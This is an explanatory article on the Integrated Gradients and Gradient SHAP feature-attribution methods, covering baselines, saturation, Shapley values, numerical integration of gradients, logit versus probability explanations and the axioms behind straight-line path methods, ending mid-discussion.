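# Integrated Gradients and Gradient SHAP: how they score input features and what they require of a model

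## Feature attribution and what a gradient can say

Integrated Gradients and Gradient SHAP explain a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature a number for its share of the prediction. Both compute that number from gradients, the rates at which the model's output changes as its inputs change. Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan of Google developed Integrated Gradients in 2016 and 2017 for deep neural networks, which pass their inputs through many layers of simple operations and have too many internal weights for anyone to read. Gradient SHAP, which some papers call expected gradients, came later and averages the same computation over many reference inputs.

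### Models, scores and labels

Both methods treat a model as a function f that takes a list of numbers, called features, and returns one number. The features can be measurements of a patient. For example, *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) uses data on 442 people with diabetes to predict how far the disease will have progressed a year later, based on ten features such as age, body mass index and blood pressure. In a photograph, the features are pixel intensities, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them.

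A classifier has several outputs. It first computes a real-valued score for each class, and many networks then use a function called softmax to turn the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Finally, the classifier returns the name of the class with the highest value, which is called the hard label. Suppose a spam filter marks every message with a probability above 0.5 as spam. If small changes to a message move its probability from 0.55 to 0.60 and then to 0.70, the label stays "spam". The label changes only at the threshold, so its gradient is undefined there and zero everywhere else. Attribution methods that use gradients therefore explain the score or the probability. A classifier that returns only labels, such as a support vector machine that outputs just the sign of its score, may still compute a score that these methods can use.

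Explaining a class's score is also different from explaining its probability. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used the raw score rather than the probability to generate images typical of a class, because an image can raise the probability of "dog" just by lowering the scores of the other classes. An explanation of the probability therefore mixes evidence for dogs with evidence against other classes, such as cats.

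### Attributions and baselines

A feature attribution gives each input feature a number that measures how much it contributed to one prediction. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define it relative to a second input, the baseline. For an input x = (x₁, …, xₙ) and a baseline x′, the attribution is a vector (a₁, …, aₙ), where aᵢ is the contribution of xᵢ to the prediction f(x). A positive aᵢ means the feature raised the output, and a negative aᵢ means it lowered the output.

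Sundararajan and colleagues justify the use of a baseline by the way people assign blame. To say that something caused an outcome is to compare the outcome with what would have happened without it. A model has no built-in way to represent an absent pixel, so the baseline has to supply one. For object recognition they use a black image. In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, the paper on a related method called DeepLIFT, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) advise users to choose the baseline according to the differences that interest them. For models that read DNA, they got sensible results from the background frequencies of the four letters and also from shuffled copies of the sequence. Because the baseline determines what the input is compared with, changing it can change the attributions for the same prediction.

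The definition specifies the form of an attribution but not which attribution is correct. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) note in *Feature Attribution from First Principles* that existing methods give inconsistent attributions for the same model and input, and that researchers still have no consensus on what a correct explanation would be. However, nearly everyone starts from the same answer for one kind of model.

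### The linear case

A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight, then adds the products and a constant: f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b. The natural attribution for feature i is therefore wᵢxᵢ. With a nonzero baseline x′, the attribution becomes wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), and the attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′).

The weight alone measures sensitivity, the effect of a small further change in an input, whereas an attribution in the sense used here measures contribution, the input's share in the result as it stands. Both are legitimate things to want, but they can rank inputs differently. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an investor whose capital after ten years is C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the sums placed in two investments. For deciding where to put the next dollar,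 the weights favour the second investment by almost ten to one. But if the investor had put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the final capital would be $115,000, of which $105,000 came from the first and $10,000 from the second. (The paper prints the last figure as $1,000, which cannot be right given its own total.) The first investment therefore contributed more, despite its smaller weight.

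### The gradient, and which gradient

Most models worth explaining are not linear and have no fixed weight per feature. What they often do have is a slope at each point. The partial derivative of f with respect to feature i is the limit of

[f(x with xᵢ raised by ε) − f(x)] / ε

as ε shrinks to zero. The gradient is the list of these slopes, one per feature. In a linear model it equals the weights, wherever one computes it. In a curved model it varies from input to input, and at any given input it supplies the weights of the linear function that best fits f close by, just as a tangent fits a curve. Simonyan and colleagues used this to draw saliency maps, pictures in which the brightness of a pixel shows the size of its slope.

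Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, had already proposed the gradient of the class probability as an explanation. The sign of each entry shows whether the probability rises or falls as the feature increases, and the size shows how strongly. One of their applications was drug discovery, where chemists decide how to modify a compound to improve its properties. The gradient alone works well for this because chemists need to know how sensitive the prediction is to each feature.

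Training a neural network usually means computing the gradient of the loss, a measure of prediction error, with respect to the model's weights, then adjusting the weights to reduce the loss. Gradient-based explanations instead use the gradient of the output with respect to the input features, with the weights held fixed. *Propagation-based explanations*, a university lecture by Covert and Lee (2022), notes that backpropagation computes both gradients by working backwards through the layers with the chain rule. The results can still be completely different. For example, take the model f(x) = w·x with w = 3, and a training example with x = 2 and correct answer 6. The prediction is exact, so the gradient of the squared error with respect to w is zero, while the gradient of the output with respect to x is 3.

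How a model was trained therefore does not determine whether gradients can explain it. A linear regression fitted by solving a system of equations, without gradient descent, still has an input gradient, equal to its weights. From here on, "gradient" means the input gradient unless otherwise noted.

### Gradient times input

If the gradient replaces the weights, weight times value becomes gradient times input: aᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ, with the derivative evaluated at x. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), an earlier paper on DeepLIFT, justified this product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the feature were set to zero. Shrikumar and colleagues observe that this makes zero the baseline whether or not the user chose it. For any other baseline x′, the formula becomes (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ.

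The estimate is exact for a linear model but can be badly off for a curved one. For f(x) = x², with baseline 0 and input 3, the output rises by 9. The slope at 3 is 6, so gradient times input gives 18, twice the actual change, because the slope at 3 is twice the average slope between 0 and 3.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau bound how far some attribution methods can differ from gradient times (x − x′). The methods share three common properties: the attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), a feature that never affects the output gets zero, and the attributions of a weighted sum of models are the weighted sum of their attributions. For a twice-differentiable model, every such method equals gradient times (x − x′) plus a remainder. If the features lie between 0 and 1, and small changes to the model cause only proportionately small changes in the attributions, the remainder's size is at most L·d·M/2. Here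 d is the number of features, M is the greatest curvature of f (the largest norm of its matrix of second derivatives), and L is a constant of the method that may depend on the input. When M is zero, the remainder is zero and all such methods agree. But the bound grows with both d and M, so it guarantees very little for a strongly curved network with 150,528 inputs.

### Saturation

The failure that led to Integrated Gradients is more basic than an error of size. It already appears in a network with one input and one ReLU, or rectified linear unit, a standard building block that returns its argument if positive and zero otherwise. Sundararajan and colleagues use the function

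f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

with baseline 0 and input 2. At x = 0 the ReLU receives 1 and returns 1, so f(0) = 0. As x grows, f grows with it at slope 1 until x = 1. Beyond that point the ReLU receives a negative number and returns zero, and f stays at 1.

| x | f(x) | Gradient at x | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 1.01 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
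| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The output rises from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, and x is the only feature, so x must account for the whole rise. But the gradient at x = 2 is zero, so gradient times input is also zero. This problem is called saturation, where the output is flat at the input even though the feature mattered for getting there. The table also shows that moving x from 0.99 to 1.01 barely changes the output, while gradient times input drops from 0.99 to 0.

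Real networks saturate too. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) dimmed thirty random photographs by multiplying all their pixels by a factor between 0 and 1, and ran them through a 22-layer image classifier. As the factor rose, the score of the top class flattened out for every photograph, and for most of them by 20 per cent of full brightness. The scores before softmax flattened as well, so softmax's compression of large scores was not the only cause.

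In one example, the network classified a photograph as "reflex camera" with a score of 0.9938, but most of the pixels with large gradients lay to the left of the camera or above it. When the researchers blacked out parts of those regions, the score rose slightly, to 0.9966. Those pixels had large gradients but were not important for the prediction, even in some way that people cannot see. This is a single picture chosen to make the point, and the survey of thirty covers only one network.

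Integrated Gradients and Gradient SHAP both address saturation by taking gradients at points between the baseline and the input, where the function is still rising.

### Shapley values and SHAP values

An alternative to using slopes is to switch features off one at a time and measure the change in output, but saturation also affects this method when there is more than one feature. Shrikumar and colleagues give an example that amounts to f(x₁, x₂) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The output rises from 0 to 1, but either feature is enough to produce the full rise. Setting just one of them back to 0 therefore changes nothing, and both features get a score of zero. When both features are necessary, the method gives too much credit instead. For f(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), removing either feature lowers the output from 1 to 0, so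 the two scores add up to 2 even though the output rose by only 1 from the baseline.

The Shapley value handles both cases. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in cooperative game theory in 1953 to value each player's position in a game. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes it as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random. For a model, the players are features. We start at the baseline, switch the features to their input values one at a time, and credit each feature with the change in output when it is switched. We then average each feature's credit over all possible orders. In the first example, whichever feature is switched first gets 1 and the other gets 0, so each averages ½. In the second, the first feature switched gets 0 and the other gets 1, so each again averages ½.

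For n features the general formula is

aᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all sets S of features that do not contain i, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S are "on". The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

The scores then depend on what "off" means. The examples above replaced an absent feature with its baseline value. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) instead define v(S) as the average prediction over the data, given that the features in S have the values they have in x. They named the resulting scores SHAP values, for Shapley additive explanations. SHAP values add up to f(x) minus the model's average prediction, so that average replaces the output at one chosen baseline as the starting point.

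Averaging over data can give credit to a feature that the model ignores. Sundararajan and Najmi construct a model f(x, y) = y², which ignores x, and data in which (x, y) is nearly always (1, 1) or (1, 2) and very rarely (5, 5). At (5, 5) the output is 25, compared with an average of about 2.5. Since x = 5 occurs only with y = 5, knowing x alone raises the conditional average to 25, so x gets half the credit for the difference, about 11.25. That may be a reasonable description of the data, but it would mislead an auditor checking whether the model uses a forbidden feature.

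Lundberg and Lee also give a simpler version, which treats the features as independent and fills in the absent ones from background data, regardless of the other features' values. This version gives the ignored x a score of zero. For a linear model, the SHAP value becomes wᵢ(xᵢ − the average of xᵢ), where the average serves as the baseline. Gradient SHAP also takes its baselines from background data.

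Shapley values take a lot of computation. Ten features have about 3.6 million orders, and a small image of 100 by 100 pixels, treated as 10,000 features, has far too many to enumerate. Sampling only a few orders is still slow because, as Sundararajan and colleagues point out, a single order takes as many runs of the network as there are features. By contrast, one backward pass through the same network computes all 10,000 slopes.

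## How Integrated Gradients computes its scores

Integrated Gradients multiplies each feature's change from baseline to input by the average slope of the output with respect to that feature between those two points. Gradient times input uses only the slope at the input, which is near zero when the output has saturated there. The average also includes slopes from where the output was still rising, so saturation at the input doesn't reduce the score to near zero.

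### The procedure

The user first picks one output f of the model, such as an image classifier's score for "fireboat", and a baseline x′, such as a black image. The method then follows the straight line from x′ to the input x, whose points are x′ + α(x − x′) for α from 0 to 1. At α = 0.3, every feature has moved 30 per cent of the way from its baseline value to its input value, so with a black baseline the point is the photograph at 30 per cent brightness. A curved path between the same endpoints would produce different scores.

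At every point on the line we take the gradient of f. We then average each feature's slopes over the line and multiply the average by the feature's total change. Sundararajan and colleagues write this as

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ [∂f/∂xᵢ at the point x′ + α(x − x′)] dα

The integral is the average slope along the path, since α runs from 0 to 1. For a linear model, the slope is wᵢ everywhere, so the formula reduces to wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ).

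The formula also corrects the score of 0 that gradient times input gave in the one-ReLU example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) with baseline 0 and input 2. The slope is 1 on the first half of the line from baseline to input and 0 on the second, so the average is ½. Multiplying this by the change in x, which is 2, gives a score of 1, equal to the whole rise in the output.

A tutorial for TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, applies the procedure to a photograph of a fireboat. The classifier's probability for "fireboat" changes little after the photograph reaches about 60 per cent of full brightness, and at full brightness the probability is about 40 per cent. Most of the score therefore comes from gradients at the darker images. The water cannons and their jets get the highest scores, rather than the boat itself, which is a reason to test the classifier on fireboats with their cannons off.

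### An example with two features

Take f(x₁, x₂) = x₁²x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). The output rises from 0 to 3. The points on the line are (α, 3α), and the two slopes there are

∂f/∂x₁ = 2x₁x₂ = 6α²  and  ∂f/∂x₂ = x₁² = α²

The average of α² as α goes from 0 to 1 is ⅓, so the average slopes are 2 and ⅓. Multiplying these by the changes in the features, 1 and 3, gives scores of 2 and 1, which add up to 3.

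At the input, the slopes are 6 and 1, so gradient times input gives scores of 6 and 3. These add up to 9, but the output rose by only 3. The total is three times too large because both slopes grow in proportion to the square of α, which makes their values at the end of the line three times their averages along it.

x₂ moved three times as far as x₁, but its score is half as large. This is because Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline divides any product of powers among its features in proportion to their exponents, and here x₁ has exponent 2 and x₂ has exponent 1.

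### Why the scores add up

The total of 3 is no accident of this example. Completeness, the property that the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), follows from two standard results of calculus. Let g(α) = f(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the output as a function of the position on the line. The chain rule gives its rate of change as the sum of each feature's slope times that feature's speed along the line, which is xᵢ − x′ᵢ:

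g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · [∂f/∂xᵢ at the point x′ + α(x − x′)]

By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the integral of g′ from 0 to 1 equals g(1) − g(0), which is f(x) − f(x′). Integrating the right-hand side term by term gives exactly the Integrated Gradients scores. So

Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = f(x) − f(x′)

The fundamental theorem does not cover an output that jumps somewhere along the line, as a decision tree's does.

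Completeness determines only the sum of the scores, so scores of 3 and 0 would also satisfy it in the example. The scores are 2 and 1 because Integrated Gradients follows a straight path from the baseline to the input.

### Computing the integral

For x₁²x₂ we can do the integral by hand. For a real network nobody can, so software takes the gradient at a finite number of points and averages. Sundararajan and colleagues divide the line into m equal steps and use the gradient at the end of each one:

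IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · (1/m) · Σₖ [∂f/∂xᵢ at the point x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)],  k = 1, …, m

With four steps, the points are α = 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The average of α² at these points is 0.469 instead of 0.333, so the scores are too high. This happens because the slope rises along the line and this rule uses the largest slope in each step. Using the midpoints instead (α = 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875) gives an average of 0.328.

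| Rule | Gradients computed | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right endpoints, 4 steps | 4 | 2.81 | 1.41 | 4.22 |
| Trapezoid, 4 steps | 5 | 2.06 | 1.03 | 3.09 |
| Midpoints, 4 steps | 4 | 1.97 | 0.98 | 2.95 |
| Gauss–Legendre, 2 points | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Exact integral | – | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The trapezoid rule, which the TensorFlow tutorial uses, averages the gradients at the two ends of each step. Gauss–Legendre integration spaces its points unevenly and weights them so that m points integrate every polynomial of degree up to 2m − 1 exactly. The slopes in the example have degree 2, so two points are enough to integrate them exactly. The explanation software documented on Seldon's *integrated gradients* page uses Gauss–Legendre with 50 steps by default, and the user can switch to left endpoints, right endpoints, midpoints or trapezoids.

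A standard bound for right endpoints appears in *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026). Applied to the line from x′ to x, it limits the error in the sum of the scores to

L · ‖x − x′‖² / (2m)

where ‖x − x′‖ is the length of the line and L is the fastest rate at which the gradient changes along it. For x₁²x₂ with four steps the bound comes to about 4.8, while the actual error is 1.22. The useful part is the m in the denominator, which means that doubling the steps halves the bound. The error itself behaved that way in *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026), where the researchers tested a variant of the method on synthetic data with 100 features.

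Midpoints are more accurate than right endpoints on smooth functions. In the example, going from four steps to eight cuts the midpoint error to a quarter, from 0.047 to 0.012, but the right-endpoint error only from 1.22 to 0.59. The gradient of a ReLU network changes abruptly at every kink, so the bound does not strictly hold there, and more accurate rules such as the midpoint rule lose much of their advantage.

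### The completeness gap and the number of steps

For a real network, the user has no exact scores to compare with, but can compute their exact total, f(x) − f(x′), with two extra runs of the model. The completeness gap is the difference between the sum of the computed scores and this total. With the exact integral, the gap would be zero. For the usual finite sums, it equals the numerical error of the integration, as Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs*. In the example, the gap is 41 per cent of the output change for right endpoints and 1.6 per cent for midpoints. Captum, a library for PyTorch, can return the gap with the scores as a "convergence delta", according to Captum's *Integrated Gradients* page.

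Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5 per cent of the correct total. They advise checking the sum and adding steps if it is off. To get within 5 per cent, x₁²x₂ needs 31 steps with right endpoints and 3 with midpoints. Their translation network needed 100 to 1,000 steps, which they attribute to the network being highly nonlinear.

The accuracy of the approximation depends on how unevenly the output rises. Suppose that, as a photograph brightens from black, the score of its top class rises and then flattens by 20 per cent of full brightness. Four right endpoints, at 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent, would miss nearly the whole rise.

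In *GNN-VIEW*, Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues (2026) explain the forecasts of a weather model with about 4.8 million input values, using average weather as the baseline. On the 50 forecasts with the largest errors, four steps accounted for a median of 96 per cent of the output change, though some forecasts fell outside the 5 per cent limit. The researchers kept four steps as the default for speed and recommend eight to users with a graphics processor. For two forecasts made during Hurricane Laura in 2020, 64 steps accounted for 99.99 per cent of the change but ranked the inputs in almost the same order as four steps did.

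Language models need far more steps than the 20 to 300 suggested in 2017. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) tested nine settings from 100 to 1,500 steps. The gap between the sum of the scores and the change in the model's output from baseline to input settled at around 500 steps for the Falcon, Llama and Mistral models. The paper used 1,000 steps for Qwen, which converged more slowly and less steadily. No single number of steps is safe for all models, so the 2017 advice to check the sum is more reliable than the range suggested with it.

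Each step requires one gradient computation, which is a forward and a backward pass. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026), which covers forecasts that banks make for regulators, estimates the total computation as roughly the number of steps times the computation for one gradient. The number of features affects this total only through the size of the model, so eight steps on the weather model take eight gradients even though it has 4.8 million inputs. The total still grows quickly with many baselines. In *XU-RS*, Achara, Sultana and colleagues (2026) explained one prompt to a language model against 128 baseline prompts, using 512 steps for most of them and 2,048 for the five hardest, which took 73,216 gradients.

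Concentrating steps where the gradient changes most can reduce the number needed. The algorithm in *Non-Uniform Interpolation in Integrated Gradients for Low-Latency Explainable-AI* (2023) spaces steps unevenly, and it met every tolerance on the gap with fewer steps than even spacing. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) estimates how fast the gradients change on about 1 per cent of a set of images, then uses that estimate to choose sampling points for the whole set.

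Feng and colleagues instead changed the model. They built a network for graph-structured data, such as molecules, entirely from polynomial operations, so that Gauss–Legendre points integrate its gradient exactly. For their four-block network, the gradient has degree at most 15, and eight points reduced the gap to rounding error. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on four of five datasets and rose on the fifth. The guarantee does not extend to ordinary ReLU networks, and each added block doubles the number of points needed.

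### What the check can miss

A large gap proves that the scores are inaccurate, but they can also be inaccurate when the gap is small, because the gap measures only the total. Achara and colleagues warn that errors in individual scores can cancel, so they also compare the scores from different numbers of points and check whether the individual scores, not just their sums, have stopped changing.

The ranking can also be correct when the gap is large. With right endpoints, both scores for x₁²x₂ are too high by the same factor, so their ranking and 2-to-1 ratio are correct despite a gap of 41 per cent. Achara and colleagues found a similar pattern on four test prompts, using random sampling over many baselines. The ranking of the words barely changed when they took more samples, with a median correlation of 0.995, but the median gap was 0.065, above their tolerance of 0.01. A gap of that size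 is acceptable for finding the most important words, but not for reporting that a word contributed 0.2.

Too few steps can also miss individual effects. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) applies a related integral to routes through a network rather than to input features. With 64 steps the integration error was negligible, but with 8 steps every route's score was exactly zero for 179 of 1,012 images.

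Preparing a baseline can also change the model's output on it, so that the scores explain the wrong difference. Achara and colleagues used Integrated Gradients to explain how undecided a language model was about an answer to a medical question, on a scale from 0 to 1. In one case, adding a test result to the prompt lowered that number by 0.479. To use the prompt without the result as a baseline, they had to align it word by word with the longer prompt, which changed the model's output on it. The number was now 0.003 higher for the full prompt than for the aligned baseline. The scores added up to almost exactly that rise, so they passed the check despite explaining the wrong comparison. Comparing the model's outputs on the baseline before and after alignment reveals the problem without computing any scores.

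Some estimators always pass the completeness check because of how they are constructed. *IG-Lens* (2026), which credits layers of a network rather than input features, adds up the observed changes in the output from one point to the next instead of the gradients. These changes always sum to the full difference, however many points are used. The gap between the sum and the full difference is therefore zero even when the estimate is poor, so it cannot help in choosing the number of steps.

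### Positive, negative and zero scores

Because of completeness, the scores have the same units as the output. A score of 2 means that the feature accounts for 2 units of the change from f(x′) to f(x), and the sign shows whether the feature raised or lowered the output, as Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025) explain in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*. In the weather model of Lucatelli and colleagues, a positive score means that the input raised the forecast above what the model predicts from average weather.

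The sign of a feature's score shows whether the feature's change from its baseline value raised or lowered the model's output. Suppose a model's risk estimate rises with blood pressure, and a patient's pressure is below the baseline. The slope is positive but the change is negative, so the score is negative, meaning that this patient's low pressure reduced the estimate.

Negative scores can be informative. Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. The edges of the lesions received positive scores and the interiors received negative ones. They concluded that the network focuses on the boundaries of lesions.

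A feature can score zero for several reasons. The model's output may not depend on the feature. The feature may have the same value in the input and the baseline, which makes xᵢ − x′ᵢ and therefore the score zero, however much the model relies on the feature. With a black baseline, for example, black pixels always score zero, which is one reason to use several baselines. The feature's effects may also cancel along the line from the baseline to the input. For f(x) = x(1 − x) with baseline 0 and input 1, the output rises to 0.25 halfway and falls back to 0, so the score is 0.

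Positive and negative scores cancel, so giving each score as a percentage of the change in the output can be misleading. If two features score +10 and −9, the output rose by 1, and the first feature accounts for 1,000 per cent of the rise. Many displays also drop the signs. The TensorFlow tutorial, for instance, adds up the absolute values of each pixel's three colour scores. The resulting picture shows where the large scores are, but its values no longer add up to the change in the output, and it doesn't show whether a pixel counted for or against "fireboat".

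### Explaining the logit or the probability

For a classifier, f can be a class's raw score, called the logit, or its probability after softmax. This choice can change the features' relative scores as well as their scale. Suppose a classifier has two features, x₁ and x₂, and two classes, "dog" with logit x₁ + x₂ and "cat" with logit x₂. From a baseline of (0, 0) to an input of (1, 1), the dog logit rises from 0 to 2, and each feature gets a score of 1. The probability of "dog" rises from 0.5 to 0.731. Because x₂ raises both logits equally, it has no effect on this probability, so x₁ gets a score of 0.231 and x₂ gets 0.

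Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, give the general formula behind this. If y_c is the probability of class c and z_j is the logit of class j, then

∂y_c/∂xᵢ = y_c · [∂z_c/∂xᵢ − Σⱼ yⱼ · ∂zⱼ/∂xᵢ]

A class's probability changes only when its own logit rises faster or slower than the weighted average of all the logits, so anything added equally to every logit cancels. Two networks can therefore produce identical probabilities for every input while their logits, and the explanations of those logits, differ widely. Lerma and Lucas conclude that Integrated Gradients should explain probabilities. People usually avoid probabilities because their gradients vanish when the classifier is nearly certain, but averaging the gradients along the line largely removes that problem.

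Practitioners differ on whether to explain the probability or the logit. The TensorFlow tutorial explains the probability. *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (2026) explains the logit to avoid saturation from the sigmoid, the two-class counterpart of softmax. Feng and colleagues also use the logit, because softmax is not a polynomial and would break their exact integration. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) provides some experimental evidence for logits. In its test on models with deliberately planted triggers, explaining logits located the relevant regions better than explaining probabilities, both for plain gradients and for methods that integrate them.

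Lerma and Lucas's argument is sound for explaining why the model reported a particular probability. But near 0 and 1, large changes in the logits produce only small changes in probability. In a two-class model, a feature that moves the probability from 0.99 to 0.999 gets a score of only 0.009, even though the difference between the two logits grows by 2.3. Logits are therefore more useful for finding what evidence the model found for a class, including evidence that came after it was already confident. Either way, the scores are hard to interpret unless they are reported with the output they explain.

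### A flaw in a chemistry network

Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to image, text and chemistry models, partly to find faults in them. One network classified questions by the type of answer they needed. It sensibly used "how many" to predict a numeric answer, but it also used the name "charles" to predict a yes-or-no answer.

The chemistry networks predicted whether a molecule would be active against a target such as a protein. Their inputs described each atom by its type, and each pair of atoms by the kind of bond between them or by their distance in the molecule. The baseline set all these features to zero. For one molecule, the bonded pairs contributed 46 per cent of the predicted score in total, and the unbonded pairs contributed −3 per cent.

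In one version of the network, several atoms in the same molecule received identical scores even though they had bonds to different atoms. This made no chemical sense, because an atom's neighbours affect how it behaves. The researchers examined the architecture and found that the scores reflected a real limitation of the network, which did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms. As a result, any two atoms of the same type, with the same number of bonds of each kind, contributed identically to the output, whatever their neighbours were.

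## Why a straight path: the axioms and the alternatives

Integrated Gradients averages slopes along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Scores computed along any other path between the two points would also add up to f(x) − f(x′), because the proof of completeness depends only on the path's endpoints. The choice of a straight line therefore needs a separate justification. The method's inventors took theirs from the economics of cost sharing, and other researchers have since had to repair the argument.

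### One prediction, many paths

A path is a function γ(t) that starts at x′ when t = 0 and reaches x when t = 1. It gives feature i the score

Aᵢ = ∫₀¹ [∂f/∂xᵢ at the point γ(t)] · γᵢ′(t) dt

where γᵢ′(t) is the speed at which feature i changes. On the straight line this speed is always xᵢ − x′ᵢ, and the formula becomes that of Integrated Gradients. Methods of this form are known as path methods.

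For f(x₁, x₂) = x₁²x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), the output rises by 3 on every path, but the features' shares differ:

| Path | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ moves first, then x₂ | 0 | 3 |
| x₂ moves first, then x₁ | 3 | 0 |
| The curve (t, 3t²) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Straight line | 2 | 1 |

When x₁ moves first, the output stays at 0 during its whole move because x₂ is still 0, so x₂ gets all the credit.

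*Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (Lerma and Lucas, 2021) illustrates the same effect with f = x₁x₂ between (0, 0) and (1, 1). For a path drawn in the unit square, the score of x₁ is the area under the path and the score of x₂ is the area above it. The diagonal gives each feature ½. The curve x₂ = x₁² gives ⅓ to x₁ and ⅔ to x₂, even though the two features play identical roles in the function.

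### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues chose their method by axioms, meaning properties that any good attribution should have, because they did not trust experiments to decide. One common experiment alters the pixels with the highest attributions and checks whether the prediction's score drops. The score may drop because the method found the right pixels, or only because the network was not trained on pictures damaged in this way. They found the same ambiguity in every test they could think of.

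The sensitivity axiom requires that if the input and the baseline differ in a single feature and produce different outputs, that feature gets a nonzero score. Gradient times input fails this requirement because of saturation. Integrated Gradients meets it because unchanged features score zero, so by completeness the changed feature's score equals the whole difference in outputs.

Implementation invariance requires that two networks with the same output for every input get the same scores, however their layers are arranged. The original example uses

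f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

These two networks differ only in where they subtract the 1, and their outputs always agree. At the input (3, 1), with baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks. DeepLIFT gives 1.5 and −0.5 for f but 2 and −1 for g. Gradients obey the chain rule, so they don't depend on how a network divides the computation into layers. DeepLIFT instead passes ratios of finite changes back through the layers, and its result does depend on that division.

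Linearity requires the scores for a weighted sum of two models to be the same weighted sum of their scores. The dummy axiom gives a score of zero to a feature that never affects the output. Any path we fix without looking at the model satisfies both, along with completeness and implementation invariance.

The remaining axiom, symmetry, does depend on the path's shape. It applies to two features that can be swapped without ever changing the output, such as x₁ and x₂ in x₁x₂ or in a sigmoid of x₁ + x₂. If the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they must get equal scores. The diagonal path satisfies this rule, but the curve x₂ = x₁² does not.

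### The origin in cost sharing

The method goes back to *Values of Non-Atomic Games*, a 1974 book by Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley, and economists use it to divide the cost of a joint project. Suppose several towns share a waterworks whose cost depends on how much water each one demands. Under the Aumann–Shapley rule, we imagine all the demands growing from zero in fixed proportion, and each town pays its own demand times the average marginal cost along the way. Replacing towns with features, cost with the model's output and zero demand with the baseline gives Integrated Gradients.

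The proportional growth comes from a game with infinitely many tiny players. *A New Baseline Assumption of Integated Gradients Based on Shaply value* (2023) describes how a coalition in such a game can be a perfect sample containing the same proportion t of all the players. The next player to arrive therefore joins a smaller copy of the whole group.

Sundararajan and Najmi show how Integrated Gradients follows from the ordinary Shapley value. They cut each feature's change into m equal parts, treat every part as a separate player, and average over all the orders in which the parts can arrive. For x₁²x₂ with input (1, 3), the score of x₁ is then 2 − 1/(2m). With one part per feature, this is 1.5, the ordinary Shapley value. It rises to 1.75 with two parts and 1.95 with ten, and approaches 2, the Integrated Gradients score, as m grows. With many parts, nearly every random order keeps the features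 at similar fractions of their total change, so most paths stay close to the straight one. For this reason, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, calls path methods the continuous analogue of methods from cooperative game theory.

### The uniqueness claim and its repair

Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that the straight line satisfies the axioms. They also made two uniqueness claims that are false as stated: that path methods are the only methods with completeness, linearity, implementation invariance and the dummy property, and that Integrated Gradients is the only path method that preserves symmetry.

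The symmetry axiom is too weak for its job. It applies only when two features have equal baseline values and equal input values, and Lerma and Lucas point out that in all other cases nothing forces the path to be straight. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give a simple example, for features between 0 and 1, in which each feature follows

γᵢ(t) = x′ᵢ + (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · t^((xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²)

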